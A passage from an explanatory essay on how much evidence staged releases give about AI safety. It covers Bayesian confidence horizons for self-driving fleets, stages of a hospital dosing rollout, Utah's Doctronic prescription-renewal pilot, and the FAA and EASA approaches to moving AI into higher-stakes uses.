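The saving comes entirely from the prior. Zhao and colleagues find that a maker whose initial confidence is 10% instead of 90% needs 476 million miles. The same formula gives about 273 million miles at 50%, close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, and zero at 95%, because the maker already believes what it set out to prove. A maker benefits from the method only if it is very confident, before any road test, of a claim 100 times stronger than the one it wants to establish.

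Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that doesn't use machine learning, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify it by conventional means. That may work for a narrow function, but 90% confidence in a hundredfold improvement looks very hard to defend for a whole car in city traffic.

The conservative calculation requires far more miles when the record includes deaths. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many miles a record with 43 deaths would need to support the claim that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers. The classical calculation gives about 5 billion miles, and the conservative one, with the 90% prior, gives 79 billion.

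### Predicting the next stretch of use

Someone deciding whether to extend a trial by six months may need to know only the chance of a mishap (any harmful event the trial is meant to avoid) during those six months, rather than the failure rate to nine decimal places. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) address this easier question in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*.

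Suppose a team is 90% confident that its system has no dangerous faults, so that failures are negligible, but assumes nothing about how bad the system is if it does have such faults. If the system then handles n cases safely, how likely is it to handle n more safely?

Let s be the chance that a *faulty* system gets through n cases. The overall chance of getting through the first n is 0.9 + 0.1s. A faulty system gets through 2n cases with probability s², so the overall chance for 2n is 0.9 + 0.1s². Dividing the two gives the chance of n more safe cases after n safe ones:

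(0.9 + 0.1s²) / (0.9 + 0.1s)

If s is close to 0, a faulty system would have failed in the trial, so the system that passed is almost certainly sound. If s is close to 1, even a faulty system hardly ever fails, so the next n cases are very likely to be safe anyway. The ratio is lowest, at 0.974, when s is about 0.49. A faulty system then has roughly even odds of surviving the trial and, if it does, roughly even odds of failing in the next n cases. Whatever the unknown failure rate is, the team has at least about a 97% chance of n more safe cases.

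Bishop and colleagues, using a method that builds on Strigini and Povyakalo's *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (2013), calculate that a team needs a prior belief of 82% to be 95% confident of an equal stretch of safe use. The formula also gives 95% when 0.82 and 0.18 replace 0.9 and 0.1.

The 97% is the same whether n is ten or ten million, because the team is always predicting a run as long as the one it has seen. Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who had no prior opinion, could give only even odds for the same prediction. The 97% doesn't apply to the people in the first trial. Before any cases, the team's probability of a clean run could be as low as 90%, so these people are exposed to the risk on the basis of the team's prior belief alone.

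With the same 90% belief, the average risk to the next patient after n safe cases is at most about 0.04/n. Roughly 4,000 safe cases would therefore bring it down to the hospital's limit of one in 100,000 for each patient, compared with 300,000 under the 3/n rule. But this average combines two possibilities. In the worst case, there is a 96% chance that the software is sound and a 4% chance that it harms about one patient in 3,800, roughly 26 times the limit. So 4,000 cases are not enough if the limit applies to the software's real failure rate.

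### How fast a fleet can grow

A maker can turn the calculation round by fixing the acceptable chance of a mishap and asking how much more use it allows. Bishop and colleagues call the answer the confidence horizon. It is k times the amount of safe use so far, where k depends on the prior belief and the confidence required. These are their figures for 95% confidence of no mishap:

| Horizon as a multiple of past use (k) | Prior belief needed | Horizon as a multiple of elapsed time, if the fleet grows steadily |
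|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72% | 0.22 |
| 1 | 82% | 0.41 |
| 5 | 92% | 1.45 |
| 10 | 93% | 2.32 |
| 100 | 95% | 9.05 |

For a short horizon, the maker can start with a prior belief well below the 95% it wants to reach, because the safe record raises its confidence substantially. When the horizon is 100 times as long as past use, however, the maker needs to be about 95% confident already, and the record adds almost nothing.

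If the fleet stays the same size, past and future use can be measured in time. With k = 5, two safe months support the remaining ten months of a one-year pilot. A mine with a fixed set of self-driving trucks could rely on one safe year for the next five.

A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, the number on the road rises in proportion to time and their total use rises with its square. The horizon ends when total use reaches k + 1 times its present level, and by then the elapsed time has multiplied by √(k + 1). The horizon in calendar time is therefore

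(√(k + 1) − 1) × time elapsed

For k = 5 this is 1.45 times the elapsed time, so one safe year supports almost a year and a half more. The rate of production makes no difference as long as it stays constant, but a sudden increase shortens the horizon. After five safe years the horizon would be 7.2 years, but if the maker then doubles production, it falls to 5.8 years. If the maker quadruples production instead, it falls to 4.5 years and takes until year eight to recover.

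In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an operator runs five vehicles on a restricted site, such as a factory, for 24 months without a mishap, a total of 120 vehicle-months. With a prior belief of 92% and k = 5, the horizon is 600 vehicle-months, or ten years for the five vehicles. The maker then starts adding ten vehicles a month, and the horizon drops to ten months. If it adds only three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. The slower start gives the operator about five more months to notice a problem before the fleet uses up the accepted risk.

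Their other example is a car for public roads. The decision maker is 80% confident that it has no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres and wants a 90% chance of no mishap during testing, which gives k = 3. One car drives 10,000 kilometres in the first month. If nothing goes wrong, three cars can drive in the second month and nine in the third. The total after three months is 13 vehicle-months, so the horizon is three times that, 39 vehicle-months, or 4.3 months for nine cars. Bishop and colleagues treat the accident rate as negligible only for about the first 100 vehicle-months, because the expected number of accidents over those 1 million kilometres is 0.01.

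Under this rule the fleet can triple every month, which seems very fast for a car the decision maker is only 80% sure about. The 90% applies to each extension separately, given that everything has gone well so far. Before the first test, the decision maker could face about a 20% chance of a mishap at some stage. A regulator who wants to limit the harm from the whole programme therefore has to examine the prior belief as well as the horizon at each step.

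The belief that failures are practically impossible is hard to check. Bishop and colleagues cite two systems that had serious faults despite expensive development and verification. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first control system of the Ariane 5 rocket was certain to destroy it. The belief may be reasonable for a simple braking monitor in a mine, but Bishop and colleagues do not think it is reasonable for the machine-learning systems that drive cars in ordinary traffic.

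They also consider the weaker belief that the failure rate is probably below some small figure. The worst-case estimate then stays at exactly that figure forever. An assessor who starts with 1 in 1,000 would still predict failures at that rate after a billion safe cases, which is absurd. To avoid this, the maker has to keep gathering other evidence, from simulation or design analysis, while the trial runs.

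### When cases don't count in full

The formulas assume that each case is independent and representative of future use, but trial cases often aren't. If a fault depends on the make of scanner, a thousand images from one scanner are closer to one case than to a thousand. Bishop and colleagues accept independence as an approximation when mishaps are rare, but they require trial cases to resemble future ones. A single test car cannot sample every region where the fleet will drive, and driving in summer provides poor evidence of safety in winter.

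Even a fair sample can contain too few of the people most at risk. In the earlier example, the most unusual 2% of patients faced a 1 in 400 risk of injury. A trial of 1,000 patients would include about 20 of them, with only a 5% chance that any of the 20 would be injured. If none were, the 95% upper limit on the group's injury risk would still be 14%. A hospital that wants its limit to protect unusual patients has to count their cases separately.

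Conditions can also change after the trial. Zhao and colleagues suppose that a maker has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city and wants to start in another. If it is 99% confident that its cars will be no more dangerous there, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death to be 95% confident of matching human drivers. If it is only 80% confident, it needs around 170 million, more than twice the original test. Changes to the system create a similar problem. An agile team makes them every few weeks, and it can rely on its earlier safety record only if it can show that each update did not make the system less safe.

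The limit also depends on how many failures staff detect. If they detect only half of the injuries, a trial with no *recorded* injuries supports a limit of 6/n instead of 3/n, and the hospital needs twice as many patients to demonstrate the same limit. Many road crashes also go unreported. Kalra and Paddock estimate 382 crashes per 100 million miles, against 190 reported. A wrong diagnosis can be harder to spot than a crash because it may look correct for months, so a short trial could end before any of its failures are discovered.

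In Bishop and colleagues' basic method, a single mishap removes all confidence in the system's safety, because it shows that the system has faults. This is sensible early on, when a safe system should almost never have a mishap. But a system that exactly meets a limit of one mishap per 100,000 cases has about a 10% chance of a mishap in its first 10,000 cases and a 50% chance by 70,000. The mishap may be bad luck, or it may come from a system ten times worse that was lucky until then. Bishop and colleagues say that their method cannot yet distinguish these possibilities. Standard statistics can, but only after far more cases and probably several more mishaps.

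### What near misses can add

Near misses are much more frequent than accidents, so a small trial can measure them. If one near miss in 100 ends in harm, the hospital's limit of one injury in 100,000 patients corresponds to one near miss in 1,000. Observing 3,000 patients without a near miss would then support the limit. Counting injuries alone would require 100 times as many patients.

Estimating injury risk from near misses depends on the ratio of 100 to 1, which the team can confirm for a new system only by observing injuries, and that is what it hoped to avoid. A ratio borrowed from human drivers or an older model may be wrong. People who misjudge a gap usually brake late, and many stop in time. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian may not brake at all, so its worst failures could occur with few near misses beforehand. An improving trend is no more reliable. Zhao and colleagues argue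 against basing safety claims on a falling rate of disengagements, the occasions when a human driver takes over from the car, although they consider such forecasts useful for planning. The rate could fall because the car has improved or because its drivers trust it more and intervene less.

Near misses are much better evidence of danger than of safety. If a dosing program recommends ten times the right dose and a pharmacist stops the order, the hospital has learned about a serious fault without injuring anyone. It can suspend the program without knowing how often such errors reach patients. A limited release is most useful for finding faults like this one that appear within a few hundred or a few thousand cases. For rarer faults, the hospital has to rely on evidence gathered before the release and on limits to what the program can do by itself.

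## What does each stage of a staged release check?

A staged release starts with tight limits on what a program can do by itself and loosens them in steps, each with a condition that must be met first. The usual order in medicine is tests on stored data, silent mode, human approval of every output, review after the output takes effect, review of a sample, and wide use with monitoring. Passing one stage never fully shows that the program is ready for the next, because each step either exposes more people to the program or removes a safeguard.

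The table applies this order to the hospital's blood-thinner program. The numbers are examples. A team should fix its own before the first test, when nobody has a result to defend.

| Stage | Who can be harmed | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Stored data or simulation | Nobody | No dangerous dose in 30,000 cases the team has never used |
| Silent mode | Nobody directly | No dangerous dose in 3,000 live cases from all patient groups |
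| Approval of every output | Patients whose errors the pharmacist misses | No dangerous dose *proposed* in 3,000 cases, including any the pharmacist stopped |
| Review afterwards | Every patient, until the review | No dangerous dose in 3,000 cases, each reviewed within a day |
| Sampled review | Every patient | No dangerous dose in 3,000 sampled cases |
| Wide use with monitoring | Every patient, in larger numbers | Last stage; return to an earlier one if bleeding rises above a set rate |

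At any stage before the last, one dangerous dose would suspend the release until the team has explained it.

### Tests that expose nobody

A team can test a model on 30,000 stored cases overnight, repeat the test after every change, and include as many patients with failing kidneys as it can find. It can also simulate events that nobody would stage, such as a child running in front of a car. These tests find errors in cases where somebody knows the right answer.

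Tests on stored records are poor at finding faults in the data. Suppose a nurse draws blood for a kidney test at eight and the result reaches the computer at eleven. If the stored record keeps only the earlier time, a test that simulates a prediction at nine will give the model a result it would not have had on the ward. Test cases also become less useful when they are reused. Each time the team adjusts the model after looking at its mistakes, the model fits those particular cases better, so the final test needs cases the team has never used.

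Silent mode exposes the problem with the kidney result, because the model has to run on whatever data have arrived. It also shows how often the model will raise an alarm. Suppose a model detects 90% of patients with a dangerous condition and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If half of the stored cases have the condition, 95% of the flags are right. On a ward where one patient in 100 has it, only about 15% of the flags are right. Staff might soon ignore such alerts, and silent mode lets the team find out how many are wrong before anyone receives them.

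Silent mode is also the only stage with live cases where risk to patients doesn't limit the number of cases. A group of hospitals could run the program on 300,000 patients without it giving anyone a dose. Judging the output takes the most work. A team can save effort by examining only the cases where the program and the doctor disagreed, but it then misses the mistakes that both made.

The team cannot learn what would have happened if somebody had acted on the output. If the program proposes 5 milligrams and the doctor gives 3, the hospital only finds out how the patient does on 3. A correct warning can look like a false alarm if a doctor notices the same danger and treats it, preventing the event the model predicted. The team also cannot learn whether staff will understand the output or trust it too much.

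Running the program silently also raises an ethical question, because it may flag a patient in real danger when nobody is looking. The patient is no worse off than without the program, but the hospital had a warning in its records. The team should decide in advance who will check for such warnings and which ones justify telling the patient's clinicians.

### Approval, and what changes when it ends

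The program starts to affect care at the stage where a person approves every output. Patients are exposed to any errors the reviewer misses, and reviewers vary a great deal in how many they catch. This stage finds mistakes that a qualified person can recognise from the information on the screen, along with practical faults such as orders that never reach the pharmacy. It does not find mistakes that occur because both the program and the reviewer lack the necessary information.

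A good record at this stage depends partly on the reviewer, so a team can easily misjudge the program from it. In the earlier example, a reviewer who caught 90% of the program's errors kept the risk of injury to one patient in 10,000. If the hospital removes the reviewer, the same program injures one in 1,000. The hospital should therefore judge the program on all the errors it proposes, including those the reviewer stopped, before letting it act alone.

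Reviewing every case afterwards is a partial substitute. It finds the same kinds of mistake, but it prevents harm only if the review happens first. A pharmacist who checks the next morning can stop a 90-day supply of the wrong blood-pressure drug after a dose or two, but cannot prevent a bleed that an overdose caused overnight. The condition for this stage should include a maximum delay before review and a reliable way to reach the patient.

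Sampled review protects fewer people still. If staff check a random 5% of cases and recognise every error they see, they find an average of one error in 20, and 59 errors must occur before they have a 95% chance of finding at least one. With a 10% sample, they find an average of one in 10, and 29 errors must occur. Sampling can therefore show that a program has become generally worse, but it is a poor way to catch an occasional dangerous dose. A hospital is more likely to catch dangerous errors if it checks all cases in the riskiest groups and samples the rest.

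Wide use finally provides enough cases for rare faults to occur and enough time for slow ones to appear, but somebody has to look for them. A patient who bleeds three weeks after a bad dose may go to another hospital, where nobody knows that software chose the dose. Monitoring therefore needs to link the program's decisions to later admissions. The hospital also needs to decide beforehand what rate of harm will make it withdraw the program.

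### Release to a small share of users

Software companies often release an update to 1% of users first, a practice known as a canary release. Monitoring software compares this group with everyone else. If a measure such as the rate of failed requests crosses a set threshold, the system automatically returns the group to the earlier version, which is called a rollback.

A staged release works very well for catching frequent faults that show up quickly. Suppose a company's service handles 10 million requests a day, and an update doubles the rate of failed requests from 0.1% to 0.2%. If the company first releases the update to 1% of users, that group makes about 12,500 requests in three hours. The company would expect 12 or 13 failures at the old rate but gets about 25, too many to attribute to chance. It can reverse the update the same morning, before the other 99% of users receive it.

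Now suppose the update instead doubles the rate of a serious harm from 1 to 2 in 100,000 requests, and the harm takes a month to appear. A full day of the trial covers 100,000 requests, so the company would expect one harm at the old rate and two at the new one. Even without the update, two or more harms would occur in about a quarter of such trials, so the company would learn very little from the result, and it would have to wait a month to get it. By then, a company that watched only its failure rate would have released the update to everybody.

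A hospital also has far fewer cases. At 1,000 prescriptions a day, a 1% group contains ten. Automatic rollback needs a signal that a computer can read within minutes, but a wrong prescription looks much like a right one. It is still worth using when data goes missing, the software crashes or pharmacists suddenly reject many more orders. Rollback restores only the software, so the hospital also needs a list of everyone treated using the faulty version for staff to call.

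### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

Utah has put several of these stages into a contract. In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce announced that an AI system would renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). The department described the program as the first of its kind that a US state had approved. Doctronic, which makes the system, already ran a health chatbot and a video service with human doctors.

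The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing and telehealth rules for 12 months. In return, Doctronic accepted limits on its system, which can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but cannot start a drug or change a treatment plan.

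A patient first proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The system checks the photo against prescription records in Surescripts, a national network, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. It then sends a renewal to the pharmacy or passes the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any point.

The agreement divides the release into three phases:

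| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The agreement has no silent mode. Doctronic's main evidence before launch was its own study of 500 urgent-care cases, in which the system's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Nolan (2026), in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*, quoted this figure as a general rate of agreement with clinicians. But urgent care mostly concerns new complaints, while a renewal depends on whether a drug the patient already takes still suits them. A silent trial on real renewal requests, with physicians deciding before they saw the system's answer, would have tested the system's renewal decisions directly.

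#### Are the 250 cases counted overall or per drug class?

Press accounts of the physician review differ from the contract. Nolan described review of the first 250 renewals in each medication category. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which relays a report by Politico, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a blog post from November, give the same count. The agreement sets the number at the first 250 *patients* processed through the system, with no division by drug. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which summarizes a critique in JAMA Health Forum, also gives 250 patients.

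The contract requires advance review of 250 renewals in total. Doctronic may have chosen to review 250 per drug class, which would be a much stronger check. Its drug list has at least nine classes, from heart drugs to contraceptives, so this would mean at least 2,250 reviews.

The difference matters most for the riskier drugs. With 250 patients and 191 drugs, the average is 1.3 patients per drug. If 2% of the patients took blood thinners, there would be five such cases. Even with no serious errors in those five cases, the upper limit on the serious error rate for that group would be 45%.

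#### What the phases could show

By the 3/n rule, or the exact formula behind it, a perfect record would support these limits at 95% confidence:

| Patients reviewed without a serious error | Upper limit on serious errors per patient | Upper limit per renewal, if the system renews for 72% |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (phase 1) | 1.2%, or 1 in 84 | 1.7% |
| 1,250 (phases 1 and 2) | 0.24%, or 1 in 417 | 0.33% |

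The last column is higher because the system cannot wrongly renew a prescription that it passes to a physician. The 72% comes from the pilot's early results.

These limits are loose for a service meant to operate at scale. A system that made a serious error for one patient in 1,000 would have a 78% chance of completing phase 1 without a serious error, and a 29% chance of completing both phases without one. If it then served 50,000 patients, it would make a serious error for about 50 of them, though not all would come to harm. The calculation assumes the reviewers catch every serious error.

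Harm that appears later is harder to count. Doctronic must tell the state about any adverse outcome "of which Participant becomes aware", so that clause does not require it to look for patients who were hospitalized.

The agreement also sets weak conditions for moving from one phase to the next. It names benchmarks for each phase, such as the rate at which physicians agree with the system, but sets no pass mark for any of them. Some benchmarks have little to do with safety. The first phase tracks the share of requests the system approves, and the third adds customer satisfaction and speed. The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, but the contract names no result that would require it to stop the pilot.

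#### What the May results measured

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months, which TechTarget reported in *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They agreed with 69% of the decisions to pass a case on and thought the other 31% were too cautious.

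According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, a second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information. The 97% figure is the share of all cases in which either physician considered the renewal appropriate. The second physician therefore approved about two-thirds of the renewals that the first had held back.

Nonalgorithmic reports that Doctronic has publicly presented this result as 97% agreement with human doctors. That figure overstates agreement, because a second review of only the disputed cases can raise the rate but never lower it. Some second physicians might also have objected to renewals that the first approved. The 91% is the better figure, but it measures only how often Doctronic's own physicians accepted a recommendation using information the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about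 a recent fall, the physician might not have known about it either.

As a rough estimate from these figures, the system in phase 2 would renew prescriptions for about 720 of every 1,000 patients and send them all to the pharmacy before a physician looked at them. The first reviewer would have held back about 65 of these renewals, and both reviewers would have held back about 22.

Most of the disputed cases would probably do no harm. Doctronic rated their risk as minor to moderate at worst. In a status report about three months into the pilot, on the web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. A third party that deliberately attacked the system found weaknesses, but the state thought they were unlikely to hurt ordinary users.

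The state welcomed the system's caution and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If it does, the cases already reviewed will be evidence about the earlier version of the system.

#### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which a physician checks for side effects and new interactions and considers whether the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without this check may spend months or years on the wrong treatment.

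The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It argued mainly that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed physician still approved every renewal. Medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and phase 2 would begin only after the system had shown consistent safety in phase 1. The state also invited the board to examine the data as they came in.

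This is a good answer to the demand for *immediate* suspension, because in phase 1 a physician reviews the system's prescriptions before they reach the pharmacy, but a much weaker answer to the board's wider objection, which applies mainly to the later phases. The state's promise of consistent safety is also hard to assess without a pass mark.

Events soon supported the board's claim that it could contribute. Doctronic's drug list left out controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Before launch, the company also removed several riskier drugs on the advice of Utah-licensed clinical experts. Members of the medical and pharmacy boards still raised concerns about the list, and the state then proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum*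 (2026) of 6 May. It also proposed regular physician visits, current laboratory values and questions about bleeding for patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban.

That last proposal is hard to reconcile with the rest of the memo. The state argued that full medical records were not essential, partly because the list already excluded the drugs for which they mattered most. Yet it wanted laboratory results for several drugs still on the list. It also acknowledged that past records help most with long-term illness, which is all the pilot covers. It did not require records because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and might lose access. Instead, Doctronic would recommend that patients share their records or have a free video visit, and would note why anyone declined.

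The board members could have raised the flecainide problem from the list alone, before the first patient. Reviewing 250 patients might not have revealed it, because perhaps only one or two would have been taking the drug.

#### Where the pilot stands

The pilot still appears to be in phase 1. Fierce Healthcare reported that it was in this phase seven months after launch, and in October 2026 the Hungarian news report *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (Origo, 2026) still described physicians approving every renewal. The original 12 months ended in late October. Nonalgorithmic described the service as open on 19 November, so the state has presumably granted the one extension the agreement allows, which can last up to a year.

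The state has since tightened the pilot. Slides from the State of Utah list clearer liability terms, the removal of one drug and an independent evaluation, which critics had found missing in March. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that two drugs had been removed by November.

Use has been far below the tens of thousands of patients that Doctronic's founders expected in the first year. According to company data that Nonalgorithmic cites from the radio station KUER, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. That is less than 26%, compared with 72% in the May results. The two figures probably have different denominators, because a request can fail before the system reaches a recommendation, for instance if the patient gives up or asks for a drug that isn't on the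 list.

Several hundred completed renewals may not represent 250 patients, since Doctronic says that many people return for a second or third prescription. Three renewals for one person are weaker evidence than one renewal each for three people. Even reaching 250 patients would not be an automatic trigger, because the state treats that number as a minimum.

Utah's newer pilots have clearer conditions. HealthDay reports that Nolla Health, whose app prescribes eight acne creams and gels, has smaller review stages of 100 and 400 patients, but the worst side effects of its drugs are mostly redness or dryness. A physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews. August AI, another renewal service, needs written approval from regulators before it reduces human oversight. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) adds that the service is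 limited to stable adults and screens them for suicidality.

The state could still add a pass mark for Doctronic. Before ending prior approval, it could require evidence that serious errors affect fewer than one renewal in 1,000. That would take about 3,000 reviewed renewals with no serious errors. At the pace of the first nine months, reviewing that many would take nearly four years, but the agreement allows at most two years.

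## Does a good record in a lower-stakes use carry over to a higher-stakes one?

Only part of a good record in a lower-stakes use carries over to a higher-stakes one. A team that starts where errors do little harm learns which faults to look for and how to catch them, and that knowledge remains useful when the stakes rise. The failure rate it measured is harder to carry over. Even if Nolla Health's app prescribed acne creams to several hundred people in Utah without a serious error, that would be very weak evidence that it could prescribe blood thinners safely.

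### Why start where errors cost little?

The case for starting with a low-stakes use is strongest for rare faults. The hospital needed about 300,000 patients without a serious bleed to support its limit of one in 100,000, and it could not responsibly gather that evidence by giving patients unproven doses. An app for skin creams could serve 300,000 people while causing little worse than redness and dryness. Its makers would also find faults unrelated to skin, such as orders that go to the wrong pharmacy or allergy lists that fail to load. They would build alarms, a review queue and a rollback procedure, and learn whether these work before anyone's life depended on them.

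A team can lower the stakes in several ways, and each leaves a different gap in the evidence. For the blood-thinner program, the options might look like this:

| What the team limits | Example | What a good record leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Recommends vitamin doses first | Drugs with a narrow margin between too little and too much |
| Reversibility | Sets one day's dose at a time, with daily blood tests | Errors that build up over weeks without a test |
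| Authority | Suggests a dose that a pharmacist must approve | Harm when nobody checks the dose |
| Range of conditions | Treats only adults with healthy kidneys | Patients with failing kidneys |
| Functions | Adjusts doses but cannot start the drug | Choosing who should take the drug at all |

Severity and reversibility are easy to confuse. A bank that wrongly freezes an account may strand a customer abroad, but it can reverse the freeze within the hour. A leaked medical record may do no visible damage for years, but nobody can undo the leak.

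Relaxing one limit at a time is usually better. If the hospital admits patients with failing kidneys and stops requiring the pharmacist's approval in the same week, it will struggle to tell which change caused any rise in bleeding.

### How do aviation regulators raise the stakes?

The US Federal Aviation Administration has made it a principle that makers should gain experience in lower-risk applications first. The advice appears in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which it released at a meeting of specialists in July 2024, according to The Air Current.

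The FAA describes two scales of risk. One, the "safety continuum", ranks kinds of flying by how much risk society accepts, with scheduled passenger flights at the strict end and experimental flights and small drones at the other. The second ranks functions within an aircraft by what would happen if they failed, using five classes that run from catastrophic to no safety effect. A function's class determines its design assurance level, which sets how rigorously engineers must develop and check it.

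A system whose failure could make a small drone lose control may need only level D, the second lowest of the five levels, although the same failure on an airliner could kill everyone on board. The FAA therefore suggests starting with functions whose failure would be minor and taking on more critical ones over time. It also warns against requiring too much for the lowest-risk uses, because expensive checks would stop companies from gaining the experience that regulators need to set rules for the highest-risk ones.

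The FAA expects this early experience to improve assurance methods, but it does not treat a clean record at one level as proof of safety at the next. A manufacturer that adds AI to an aircraft with a standard airworthiness certificate must have the aircraft certified again. Even if a landing aid had flown 10,000 hours on drones without a mishap, the maker of an airliner version would have to show that it works on an airliner and that the crew and passengers would survive its failures.

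This caution makes sense because, as the FAA points out, engineers can't trace a neural network's behaviour back to requirements as they can with ordinary code. An engineer adapting the landing aid for an airliner therefore can't tell which parts of its behaviour depended on flying low and slowly.

The FAA's principle doesn't specify how much low-risk experience justifies moving to a higher-risk use. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research that ended in September 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

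#### Europe's levels of authority

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts systems by the role they leave to people. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) set out four levels:

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision | Has no direct contact with the system |
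| 1 | Helps with information, analysis or a decision | Decides and acts |
| 2 | Takes some decisions or actions automatically | Works with the system and oversees it |
| 3 | Runs an operation | Intervenes rarely or not at all |

Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper, from March 2024, divides Level 2 in two. At Level 2A, the designers fix in advance how the pilot and the system split the work. At Level 2B, the pilot and the system can change the split during the flight. During a descent, for example, the system might manage speed while the pilot manages attitude and trim. A good record at 2A would leave these changes untested, and during a change the pilot and the system could each leave the same job to the other.

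Issue 02 applies only to Levels 1 and 2, and to models that stay frozen after approval. Proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) released in June for consultation until 12 August, extends the guidance to Level 3, where the person may be at a remote station or absent. The rules are behind the guidance. EASA proposed its first detailed specifications in November 2025, and these prepare the industry for Levels 1 and 2, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). The agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation.

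A Level 1 system that only advises a pilot could still contribute to a crash, so a low level does not mean low stakes. Issue 02 covers equipment whose failure could contribute to anything from a minor problem to a catastrophe, and EASA therefore wants the evidence to match both the risk and how far people rely on the system. A software tool may need no formal qualification if somebody independently checks everything it produces, but it does need qualification once people rely on it in safety work without that check. Although the software is the same, its earlier record came from a use in which somebody else caught its mistakes.

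Aviation projects also combine several limits on how a system is used. Inside Unmanned Systems' *EASA discusses autonomous operations in new artificial intelligence paper* describes an experimental taxiing system that the crew can override or disconnect at any time. AIN's *EASA addresses AI implementation updated concept paper* (2024) describes a landing aid at the lower end of Level 1 that works only with hard-surface runways, in daylight and good visibility. Even years of perfect performance under those conditions would provide no evidence about how the landing aid would perform on grass strips or in fog.

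### When does a failure rate transfer?

A safety case is valid only for the setting it specifies, and outside that setting a system can cause harm without malfunctioning. The National Academies point to a separate standard, ISO 21448, for vehicles that work as intended but encounter situations they cannot handle.

Bishop and colleagues' requirement that trial cases resemble future ones applies here too, but their argument allows an exception. If a maker can show that the new conditions are no more dangerous than the old ones, it can use the old record, because any error from the difference in conditions will overstate the risk.

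That exception matters because higher stakes do not always mean harder cases. Printed drug labels may be easy for software that has learned to read scrawled addresses on parcels. Its error rate on parcels would then be a cautious estimate for labels, although a mistake with a drug does far more harm. More often, moving to a higher-stakes use brings harder cases as well as more harmful errors.

#### The same accuracy, five times the missed birds

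Suppose an airport has a camera program that detects flocks of birds. The airport first uses the program to draw a monthly map of where birds gather, so that staff know where to cut the grass. Later it wants to use the program to delay a take-off when a flock is in the way. The map uses midday pictures, but many take-offs happen at dawn, when a dark flock is hard to see against the ground.

| | Monthly map | Take-offs |
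|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Pictures with a flock | 100 | 100 |
| Flocks missed | 10 | 50 |
| False alarms | 190 | 150 |
| Overall accuracy | 98% | 98% |

The program is 98% accurate in both uses, but it misses 10% of flocks when used for the monthly map and 50% when used for take-offs. Overall accuracy is useless here because a program that always answered "no birds" would score 99%. A few missed flocks hardly change a monthly map. But if one in 50 take-offs into an undetected flock damages an engine, using the program for take-offs would lead to about one damaged engine in every 10,000 take-offs. Somebody who relied on its record from the map would predict one in 50,000.

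Improving the program for mapping can even make it worse for take-offs. Suppose the mapping staff adjust it to reduce false alarms, and it then raises 100 fewer of them but misses 20 more flocks. Its accuracy on the map rises from 98% to 98.8%, and the map may well be better as a result. But the program is now worse for take-offs because it misses more flocks.

The airport can still use part of the record if it has counted errors separately for each kind of picture. For the new use,

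expected harm per case = sum over groups of (share of cases × error rate × harm per error)

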